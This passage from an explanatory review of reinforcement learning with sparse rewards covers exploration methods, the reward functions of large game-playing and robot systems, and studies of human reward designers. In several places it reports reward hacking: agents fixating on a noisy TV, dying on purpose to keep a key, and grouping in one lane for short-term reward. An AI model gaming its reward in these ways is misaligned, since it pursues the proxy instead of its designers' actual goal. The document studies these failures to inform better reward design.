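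Later work has overtaken that score, and novelty bonuses have worked less well on other tasks. Li and colleagues added RND and two related bonuses to an algorithm that learns from demonstrations. When the agent had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, RND raised the success rate considerably, though more slowly than SLOPE did. On peg insertion, the agent did worse with each of the three bonuses than with none. Li and colleagues suggest that only a narrow range of movements is useful for inserting a peg, and that the bonuses drew the agent towards unfamiliar movements outside that range.

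### The noisy TV

A novelty bonus relies on unfamiliar observations becoming familiar once the agent has seen enough of them. A television showing random pictures stays unpredictable, so an agent that earns a bonus for whatever it cannot predict can stand in front of the screen and keep collecting the bonus without exploring.

Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe two experiments in which researchers built such a television into a simulated 3D environment and gave the agent an extra action that changed the picture. Both experiments used a bonus called ICM, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next observation but is designed to ignore anything the agent cannot affect, such as leaves blowing in the wind. Because the agent could change the channel, ICM did not ignore the television, and the agent became fixated on it.

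RND has a similar weakness. When two groups of researchers added random noise to every frame of Montezuma's Revenge, RND's score fell to nearly zero. Each frame was new whether or not the agent moved, so exploring earned the agent little extra reward.

This is reward hacking, with the novelty bonus as the proxy reward. The designer wants the agent to explore places that might matter for the task but can measure only how surprising they are. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla add in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* that an agent trained only on novelty bonuses can keep exploring distracting areas even after it has found the task's reward. Their method therefore combines a novelty bonus with a second added reward, which the algorithm adjusts to increase the task reward the agent earns.

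Novelty bonuses can also fail without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, the way back from the key looks almost the same as the way there, so an agent that has just picked up the key sees little new on the return trip. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe an agent with an older novelty bonus that discovered about 15 rooms when it had six lives per episode. It had learned to die straight after taking the key, which returned it to its starting position with the key still in hand. With only one life per episode, it never left the first room.

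### Turning failures into successes at something else

Hindsight relabelling gets a learning signal from attempts that earned no reward, without a bonus for novelty. The policy takes the goal as one of its inputs, so the same network can learn to reach many different goals. Suppose the agent has to push a block to point A and pushes it to point B instead:

1. The algorithm stores the episode with its original goal, A, and a reward that records the failure.
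2. It also stores a copy in which the goal is B, or some other state that the agent reached.
3. It recalculates the rewards in the copy, which now records a success.
4. It trains on both versions, so the agent learns how to get the block to B.

*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the result as an implicit curriculum. The early copies contain goals that an agent can reach by acting at random. As the agent improves, the later copies contain goals closer to the real target.

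In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used this method to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects. The reward indicated only whether the arm had completed the task. Relabelling was crucial to making training possible, and the trained policy also worked on a physical robot. The researchers presented the method as a way to avoid complicated reward design.

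Relabelling needs a goal that the agent can represent and a test of whether a state satisfies it. Learning to reach nearby goals must also help the agent reach the real one, as it often does when the goals are positions on a table. It doesn't help with the 20-choice lock if the goal is only an open lock, because every failed attempt ends with the lock closed, and practising many ways to leave it closed doesn't help the agent find the combination.

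### Returning before exploring

Random exploration wastes much of its effort on getting back to places that the agent has already reached. An algorithm called Go-Explore separates the return from the exploration. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a loop that starts with an archive containing only the starting state:

1. Choose a state from the archive, preferring promising ones.
2. Return to it without any random actions.
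3. Explore at random from there.
4. Add any new kinds of state to the archive, along with the route to each, and replace old routes when better ones turn up.

The archive groups similar states into "cells" because storing every state would take too much memory. Once the search has found a good route, further training turns that route into a policy that can cope with small deviations.

In the reset corridor from the previous section, an agent can always return to the farthest square it has reached and then make one random move. For each square after the first, it fails once on average. After each failure, it only has to walk back to the farthest square, so it needs about 229 steps on average instead of 1.6 million. If a simulator can restore a saved state directly, the agent doesn't have to walk back, and the average falls to 39 steps.

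*First return, then explore* (2020) developed the method further. In their 2023 review, Catacora Ocana and colleagues report that it scored about 40,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, the best result for any machine learning method up to then. The human record was 1.3 million.

Go-Explore needs a reliable way to return to the states in its archive. In a simulator it can restore a saved state, and in a deterministic environment it can repeat the same actions. Elsewhere it has to train a policy to get back, which may itself be difficult. Its exploration also depends on what the cells record. If they record where the agent is but not whether it has the key, the cells it crosses on the way back from the key will count as already visited.

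Other methods rely even more on resetting. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe a "reverse curriculum", which starts episodes beside the goal and moves the starting point farther away as the agent improves. With only a final reward, it trained a simulated robot to fit a ring onto a peg and to insert a key, while a standard algorithm made no progress. The method also needs moves to be reversible, because it finds new starting states by exploring outwards from the goal. If the goal is at the bottom of a cliff that the agent cannot climb, the method cannot find a starting point at the top.

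### One goal and no reward function

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, gave the agent a single observation of the finished task and no reward of any kind. In one task, this was an observation of a block sitting in the correct bin. The agent tries to reach that state in every episode. The learning signal comes from the order of events in its own experience:

1. Take a state and action from a past episode, together with a state that came later in the same episode.
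2. Take some other states at random from the agent's past experience.
3. Train a pair of networks to give a higher score to the state that really did come later.
4. Train the policy to choose actions with high scores for the goal it has been set.

In step 4, the algorithm practises on many states from past episodes, and not just the final goal. The score for a state s, an action a and a goal g approximates

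log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g),

where Q measures how likely the agent is to reach g after taking the action, and ρ(g) is how common g is in the agent's experience overall. Every episode provides data for this comparison, even if the agent never gets near the goal.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with a robot arm and one spiral maze. An agent acting at random never succeeded at any of the robot tasks in 600,000 episodes of each. An agent trained with the method first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins and 15,895 at inserting a peg. Before it first succeeded, the agent had learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, although it received no reward for any of these stages.

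The researchers expected the method to fail, because the agent's scores for a goal it has never reached should be close to meaningless. They still cannot explain why it explores so well. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the pair of networks with a single network that took the state, action and goal together as input, so the way the networks represent states seems to matter.

They also trained a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), in three ways: with a sparse reward, with a sparse reward plus hindsight relabelling, and with a dense hand-written reward. All three agents rarely reached the goal. The agent trained with the dense reward learned to earn more of it, but this didn't lead it to complete the tasks.

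"No reward" needs some qualification, because in a task with separate, countable states, the method's objective is mathematically the same as a reward of 1 for each step spent at the goal. The designer still has to specify the goal, but can do so with an example instead of a formula. This works much better for putting a block in a bin than for driving safely, which no single final state captures.

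Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, kept a sparse reward for coming within a set distance of the goal and had the agent choose its own intermediate goals. It picks them from states it has already reached, by maximising

α [V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α) [V(g, g\*) + βσ(g, g\*)].

Here s₀ is the start, g is the candidate goal and g\* is the final goal. The agent trains several value networks; V is their average estimate and σ is how much their estimates differ. The first bracket favours goals that the agent can probably reach but has not mastered. The second favours goals that seem to lead, or might lead, towards the final one. The algorithm adjusts α so that the agent reaches about half the goals it sets itself. After reaching a goal, the agent explores at random. It also uses hindsight relabelling.

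The second bracket matters most when there are many directions to explore. DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six dimensions, while methods that chose new and reachable goals without regard to the final goal failed in mazes with more than three. Methods based on curiosity bonuses did not reach the goal even in the easier versions of the main tasks. In a difficult maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the researchers replaced the learned estimate of direction with a hand-written measure of straight-line distance to the goal. This made exploration only marginally faster.

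Diaz-Bone and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the distance to the goal and does not depend on the size of the space around it. This result is compatible with the exponential lower bounds because Diaz-Bone and colleagues assume that the agent can generalise from goals it has reached to the direction of the final goal, which is possible in a maze but not in the lock.

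### What a failed run can establish

If even one agent learns a task from a sparse reward, intermediate rewards were not necessary for that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different algorithm or a longer run might have succeeded. Popov and colleagues, for example, used a sparse reward to train agents to stack a brick that was already in the gripper. With the standard version of their algorithm, the agents had made no visible progress after 1 million steps. With the same reward but 40 network updates per step instead of 1, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps.

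The length of training also varies widely. Li and colleagues stopped their main simulated runs after 500,000 steps, while Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained agents in the mazes for 50 million. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, all 600,000 random episodes failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200,000 (at 95% confidence). That rate would be far too low for learning on a real robot but might be enough in a fast simulator.

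Comparisons with shaped rewards depend on how good the shaped reward and the algorithm are. SAC did badly with dense rewards in Liu and colleagues' tests, but they note that earlier researchers had solved these tasks with the help of dense rewards. Their result shows only that one algorithm with particular dense rewards did worse than a method that explored better, not that shaping was useless.

The researchers also choose the tasks, usually ones that suit their question. Stacking bricks divides neatly into reaching, grasping and placing, so partial rewards are easy to define. The tasks in the single-goal experiments have a final state that the designer can show to the agent. Li and colleagues chose two tasks for comparing exploration bonuses because their baseline did poorly on them. These choices don't invalidate the results, but they make averages over such tasks a poor guide to how often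 designers in general need intermediate rewards.

Most of the evidence also comes from simulators, where resets are easy and millions of attempts are practical. Li and colleagues trained a physical robot arm with sparse rewards for about an hour per task. SLOPE succeeded in all 20 test trials at pressing a button, and in 65% of trials at pushing a cube and at grasping one. The robot needed no hand-written stage rewards, but it relied on 1 to 10 human demonstrations per task and on a person who watched the training, judged each success and took over when the robot went wrong.

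## What large game-playing and robotics systems were rewarded for

The experiments in the previous section used short tasks, which the researchers often picked because they suited a comparison of rewards. The designers of large systems instead wanted a program that could beat professional players or finish a long task, and their published reward functions show how much guidance they gave it.

### OpenAI Five

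Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions per hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which started from random parameters and learned by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. Hand-written scripts handled a few decisions, such as which items to buy.

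The reward function had about 20 terms. These are the main ones:

| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in an ancient's health | 5 for the full amount | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | One hero |
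| Change in own health | 2 for the full amount | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | One hero |

The designers subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which the agent already gets rewards for. The penalty keeps the total reward for a kill from being too large, but the total is still positive. A designer who adds up many signals has to keep track of such overlaps.

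Most of the terms reward a change in a score. A hero that loses half its health and then recovers it receives a net reward of roughly zero, so it can't gain by repeating the cycle. Berner and colleagues based this design loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply to their reward. Gold is one exception, because the agent keeps the reward for gold after spending it.

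The team wrote the reward function once, at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game. dfarhi (2018) describes an earlier version in *Dota Reward Function* and says the team had adjusted the weights only a handful of times. The two versions differ in places. For example, the reward for landing the final blow on a minor enemy is 0.16 in the 2018 version and −0.16 in the final paper.

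### Keeping the added rewards from distorting play

The designers processed these rewards in three further ways before the agent received them.

First, they subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so two teams that collected gold at the same rate would both get nothing for it. Otherwise, both teams could have done well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. The subtraction also rewards defence automatically, because a team that protects its tower stops the enemy from earning a reward that would be subtracted from its own.

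Second, they shared rewards within the team. If ρ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ at 0.2, the first hero gets 0.84 and each of the others gets 0.04. With τ at 0.97, the first gets 0.22 and the others 0.19. In the 2018 version, τ rose from 0.2 to 0.97 during training. A low value makes it easier for a beginner to learn which of its own actions paid off, while a high value stops skilled heroes from competing with their teammates for gold. In a test of early training, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

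Third, they multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on and collect rewards faster, so the learning algorithm would otherwise have concentrated on the late game. The scaling also makes winning matter more relative to the other rewards over time. In the table, a barracks is worth more than a win, but after 30 minutes it is worth only 1.3, while a win is still worth 5.

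These measures did not prevent every distortion. At one stage the five heroes learned to stay together in a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fight whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The designers responded by adding the penalty for being in the wrong lane. They later trained agents with and without lane assignments and found that the assignments provided little benefit, so a published reward function can contain terms that the system didn't need.

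A reward function can contain errors. OpenAI (2018) reports that a bug gave the agent a large negative reward for reaching level 25, and that the version with the bug still beat amateur teams.

### Training OpenAI Five on wins alone

OpenAI tested twice whether an agent could learn Dota 2 without the shaped reward. The first test used a simpler version of the game with one hero on each side. An agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than one with the shaped reward, and its progress stalled for a while partway through training. It reached a skill rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional player, while the best agent trained on the shaped reward reached 90.

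The second test used the full five-a-side game and a different rating scale, on which a random player is rated 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A hand-written program that could defeat beginners was rated about 100. The agent trained only on wins and losses reached 155, which surprised Berner and colleagues, but it needed far more games than an agent with the shaped reward and played the opening badly. The version that beat the world champions was rated 254, but it trained for ten months, whereas the win-only test was a small experiment. Nobody knows what rating the win-only agent would have reached with the same resources.

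The two agents in the second test also had different discount factors, which helps explain what the added rewards do. The shaped agent used about 0.9993. At that rate, a win 20,000 steps away is worth less than a millionth of its full value at the start of the game, so a reward for winning alone would hardly affect early decisions. The win-only agent used 0.99996, at which the same win keeps about 45% of its value. Berner and colleagues give credit assignment as their reason for the detailed reward. The win-only agent's results support that, since it found wins but took much longer to learn from them.

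*Gym-μRTS* (2021) uses a similar reward for a smaller strategy game. The agent gets 10 for winning, 1 for each resource it harvests and 4 for each combat unit it produces. Three combat units therefore earn more than a victory, and the paper acknowledges that such rewards can outweigh winning. In the grid example, the designer could fix this problem by raising the reward for the goal to about 49. *Gym-μRTS* avoided very large rewards for winning because they seemed to make the learning algorithms perform worse, although the evidence for this was anecdotal.

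### Twelve milestones on the way to a diamond

In Minecraft, a player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and must make a series of better and better tools to get a diamond. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), this takes an experienced human about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained an agent, DreamerV3, to obtain a diamond in Minecraft from scratch. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises on futures that the model predicts. In each episode, the agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items. The first five come from trees: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. With the wooden pickaxe, the agent can mine cobblestone, which it needs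 to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. It can then mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelt the ore into ingots in the furnace, and use the ingots to make an iron pickaxe, which can mine a diamond.

The agent needs a record of which rewards it has already received, as with the partial reward on the grid, so Hafner and colleagues gave it a list of the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode. They also added 0.01 to the reward for each heart of health it regained and subtracted 0.01 for each heart it lost, but did not investigate whether this helped.

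They trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond. They also trained three other algorithms, and none of those agents ever did:

| Algorithm | Average return at the end of training | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | Yes |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | No |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | No |
| PPO | 5.1 | No |

Success therefore depended on the learning algorithm as well as on good milestones. Even DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes by the end of training.

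Hafner and colleagues accurately describe these rewards as sparse, since an agent can receive at most 12 milestone rewards in 36,000 steps. They are also partial rewards. Whoever chose the milestones knew which tools lead to a diamond and in what order. The agent had to work out the rest, including how many of each item it needed for the next step.

The paper does not report a run that rewarded only the diamond, but its discount factor suggests that the agent's first decisions would have received practically no credit, even if it had found a diamond by chance. DreamerV3 used a discount factor of 0.997, which reduces a reward 24,000 steps away to about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value. If the milestones were evenly spaced, the next one would be 2,000 steps away, and its reward would keep about 0.25% of its value.

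Two other approaches relied on human play. According to Hafner and colleagues, VPT learned from recordings of people playing and then used reinforcement learning on 720 processors for nine days. DreamerV3 took about as long on one processor. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned the task entirely from recorded play. Its reward was also sparse, but the recordings contained examples of each stage, so the agent did not have to discover those stages by exploring.

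### Rewards for robots

A robot's designer also has to worry about how the robot reaches its goal, because some methods would break the machine or work only in the simulator. The usual reward for a walking controller starts with a term for matching a commanded speed and direction. The designer then subtracts penalties for:

- large forces in the joints, which would strain the motors
- abrupt changes between one action and the next, which would make the robot shake
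- contact between the ground and anything other than the feet, so that the robot does not crawl or slide along on its knees.

Racing robots have similar rewards. Swift, a University of Zurich drone controller that beat human champions in 2022, was trained with a reward that had four terms, none of them for winning a race. One rewarded the net reduction in distance to the next gate on the course, so flying back and forth gained nothing. Another rewarded the drone for pointing its camera at that gate, because it used the camera to work out where it was. The other two favoured smooth commands and penalised crashes.

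Many of these terms describe things the designer wants, rather than hints to help the agent explore. A robot that explored perfectly would still need a penalty for damaging its motors, because the designer wants the motors to last. The progress term, by contrast, helps the agent find its way round the course. The number of terms in a robot's reward is therefore a poor measure of how much help random exploration needs, but it gives some idea of how much the designer has to specify.

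### AlphaZero and the value of an equal opponent

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used a much simpler reward: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its program, AlphaZero, received no reward for capturing pieces or controlling the board. Starting from random parameters, it trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. A predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had already learned Go in a similar way.

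AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and favours the move that the simulations explored most.
2. The rules determine the result, z.
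3. The algorithm adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π, the proportions in which the search explored each move.
4. The program plays more games with the updated network.

Step 3 minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

This works partly because a game played to the end always has a result, but the results also have to vary. A beginner that played only Stockfish would almost always lose, and if every game ends the same way, the agent cannot tell its better moves from its worse ones. When two copies of the same beginner play each other, every game that isn't drawn has a winner, however badly both play.

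The variance of the result measures this advantage. If an agent wins with probability x and otherwise loses, the variance is proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest, at 0.25, when the players are evenly matched. For an agent that wins one game in a million, the variance is about 250,000 times smaller. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the agent, so the games stay close throughout training. OpenAI calls this a natural curriculum.

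Self-play addresses exploration, and step 3 helps with credit assignment. The correction rule in the grid example passed a reward back by one move each time the agent succeeded. AlphaZero trains its prediction for every position in a game directly on the final result. That result is misleading for some positions, because a player can win after a bad move, but these errors tend to average out over millions of games.

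AlphaZero knew the rules from the start and used them in its search, so it could examine the consequences of a move without playing it. Its designers also ended very long games of chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and counted them as draws. A chess game lasts about 80 moves, which is short compared with a Dota 2 game.

The designers of Go programs had little choice but to leave out intermediate rewards. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from records of human games or from self-play. Chess had such rules, and Stockfish depended on them, but AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish without them.

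Self-play needs a contest in which weak players can still beat each other. Two random agents that compete to open the 20-choice lock will almost always draw, because neither opens it. Stacking bricks and finding diamonds have no opponent. The closest equivalent to self-play in the previous section is DISCOVER, which sets an agent goals that it reaches about half the time.

### Why AlphaStar began with human games

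*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a system that plays a two-player strategy game. Although the game has a clear result, AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games instead of starting from random play. It then used reinforcement learning, with AlphaZero's reward of +1, 0 or −1 and no discounting. The finished system ranked above 99.8% of human players.

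The designers' reason was exploration. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will make it less likely to build them. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to build and use them skilfully, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps that random exploration is very unlikely to produce. An equal opponent doesn't solve this problem, because a copy of the agent hasn't learned to use aircraft well either.

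Human games continued to guide AlphaStar during reinforcement learning. The algorithm penalised it when its action probabilities differed greatly from those of the agent trained to imitate human players. In some games it also received rewards for following a build order, the sequence in which a human player had constructed buildings and units. These are shaped rewards, but the designers didn't have to decide themselves which buildings were good.

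Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of human data in a simplified setup with one map and one type of army:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

A program that never acts has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the game's own "very easy" opponent has 418, so the agent without human data remained extremely weak. Starting from imitation helped a great deal, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. It added more when the designers also kept the agent close to human play.

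This comparison limited training to 10 billion steps, so it doesn't rule out that training from scratch could succeed with more steps. It shows that self-play and a clear result are sometimes not enough, even at a very large scale.

AlphaStar also needed a more careful choice of opponents. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that plays only its latest copy can cycle through these strategies without improving. The designers therefore kept a league of past and present agents. For some agents in the league, they chose each opponent with probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of winning. This is the same expression as the variance above. An opponent the agent beats half the time comes up about 25 times as often as one it beats 99% of the time.

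### What published reward functions leave out

These systems show that agents can achieve a lot with shaped rewards, and that some can do so without them. They are much weaker evidence about how often designers need shaping, because systems such as OpenAI Five and AlphaZero also differ in their algorithms, computing power and use of human knowledge.

Only an experiment that changes the reward and keeps the rest of the system fixed can separate the reward's effect from the effects of everything else, and large projects seldom run one. OpenAI's two tests that rewarded only wins are unusual, and the second also had to change the discount factor. Berner and colleagues say their experiments were too expensive to investigate every detail, and they made some major choices for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

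Common practice does not settle the question either. Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and often build their knowledge of a task into the reward instead of using a dedicated exploration method. They suggest that this is because general exploration methods may still have to visit every state. But a designer might also prefer a shaped reward because it is quick to try or lowers the cost of a project that would be feasible without it.

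The published record also consists almost entirely of successes. If an agent learned to collect gold and never attack, its designers would probably change the reward, train again, and describe only the final version in their paper. Berner and colleagues report that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well. Papers rarely report how many reward functions the designers tried and discarded, so it is hard to tell whether this is typical or whether Berner and colleagues were lucky or knew the game unusually well.

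## Surveys and user studies of people who design reward functions

A few researchers have asked reward designers about the work that published papers leave out, or watched them do it. These studies are small, but they reveal much more about what goes into a shaped reward than a published formula does.

### What a designer has to decide

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list what a reward for a self-driving car might need to cover: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside it. The designer has to choose which of these to include, express each as a number and decide how much each should count. They then train an agent, watch it drive, change the reward and train again.

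Even progress is hard to measure. An obvious choice is the fraction of the route that the car covers on each step, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. But a car that always stops halfway then earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues would prefer a taxi service that cancels half the time to one that always drops them off halfway to work.

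Traffic law is harder still, because the penalties for breaking it include fines, time in court and prison, which have no common unit. Passengers' experience is vague as well as hard to measure. A driver who brakes late can frighten them even if the car stops in time. The designer could ask passengers to rate each trip, but people report their experience unreliably.

Designers usually multiply each measure by a weight and add up the results. Knox and colleagues suggest converting every measure into money instead, which would remove the need for weights. The US Department of Transportation already puts a dollar value on preventing a death ($11.6 million in 2020). The designer would still have to avoid counting the same thing twice. A collision penalty and a repair charge both count damage to the car, just as rewards for kills and gold in Dota 2 overlap because a kill also brings gold.

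### Ten rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They examined ten of them in detail and wrote to the authors to fill in what the papers left out. Of their eight checks, two look for outcomes that a reward omits or counts twice. The other six gave these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive? | Clearly in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
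| Does crashing halfway earn less than staying parked? | In 2 of 9 papers |
| Does a car have to be safer than a drunk teenager before driving earns more than parking? | In 0 of 9 papers |
| Do trained agents exploit the reward? | One mild case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper fully specify the problem? | 1 of 10 papers |

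Eight of the ten papers in the detailed review used hints, such as rewards for overtaking, steering straight and staying in the centre of the lane. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. None of the eight separated the hints from the reward for driving well, so when a trained car drives badly, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or the reward encouraged bad driving.

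The drunk teenager comes from a calculation of the crash rate at which driving and parking earn the same return. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −50. If the car completes a trip with probability *p* and otherwise crashes, the two options are equal when

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 5/6, or five completed trips for each crash. Counting the half trip before the crash, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash. If a trip is 10 km long, an agent that crashes once every 60 km earns more by driving than by staying parked.

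In seven of the nine papers that allow a comparison between driving and staying parked, driving earns more reward even if the car is certain to crash. The strictest of the nine reward functions still gives more reward for driving than for staying parked when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

These comparisons have some limits. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so the agents were maximising somewhat different returns from the ones compared. And a designer can have a good reason for a small crash penalty, since an agent that still crashes often might respond to a large one by learning never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty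 and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves, which is similar to what Skinner did with his pigeon.

Every team that described its process had written a weighted sum and adjusted it until an agent drove satisfactorily. This probably explains why Knox and colleagues saw no blatant exploits in the papers, since the designers would have fixed them before publishing. But trial and error catches only the faults that appear in the runs the designer watches, which use one algorithm and one length of training. Other researchers would also struggle to repeat most of these experiments, because only one paper in ten gave its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode in full.

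### Thirty people and a grid

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 practitioners in which 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward function.

Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. On each step, the agent can move, eat or drink. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, stays thirsty until it drinks, and can't eat while thirsty. It is hungry on every step except the one right after it eats. The aim is to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

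A reward function for this task consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The intended objective is also easy to write down as 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

The participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course on it. They had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a cash bonus for the ten best results. All the available algorithms could learn from the simple reward above, but 97% of participants added shaping anyway. Participants tried about four reward functions each, on average.

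Booth and colleagues counted a reward as valid if the best policy for it scored as well on the real task as the best policy for the simple reward. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when the two were in opposite corners. The reward was supposed to work for every layout, so 53% of participants had submitted an invalid one.

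One participant wrote a reward function whose best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. It assigned −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The ranking looks sensible, but an agent that stays at the water drinking earns 0.3 on almost every step. If it goes to find food, it soon becomes thirsty and loses 1 on each step of the way back that it is both hungry and thirsty.

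In the comments Booth and colleagues recorded, 83% of participants set reward values by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The researchers considered this the main cause of invalid rewards. The bonus for moving right or down on the grid in the first section had a similar fault.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents with each of 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, then ranked the functions by the agents' performance on the real task during training. When they repeated this with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Changing the step size gave a correlation of 0.11.

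Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With one of the participants' rewards, agents trained with a version of DQN spent about 28 of the 200 steps per episode not hungry, averaged over training, while agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, spent about 3. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it performs better than an alternative with the designer's own algorithm and settings but worse across a wider range of them. A comparison between a new algorithm and older ones is unfair to the older ones if researchers tuned the reward with the new one.

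The paper reports that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards, counting only those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. This is weaker evidence than the computer experiment. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if any other reward the participant had tried did clearly better (a difference of 4 steps per episode) with at least one of three standard algorithms. They didn't check whether the submitted reward was better with the participant's own algorithm, so someone who just picked a poor reward would also count.

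They advise writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn it. The designer can then tune the training reward freely and judge the result by the reward that defines the task. Knox and colleagues recommend the same separation.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Another response is to treat the designer's reward as evidence about the goal rather than a final statement of it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in "Inverse Reward Design" (2017). A reward written with certain environments in mind probably produces good behaviour in them, but it may be wrong about anything they didn't contain.

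Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, give the example of a designer who tests a self-driving car only in clear weather and forgets to make it slow down on wet roads. The method considers many possible true rewards θ. For each θ, it assumes that the probability of the designer writing a reward *w* is

P(*w* | θ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ; θ)).

Here ξ is the behaviour that *w* produces in the designer's environments, R(ξ; θ) is the return of that behaviour under θ, and β is the designer's competence. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each θ. A true reward that penalises speeding on wet roads and one that doesn't will give the same return to any behaviour on dry roads, so the written reward is not evidence for one over the other. Both remain possible, so a cautious planner can slow down in the rain.

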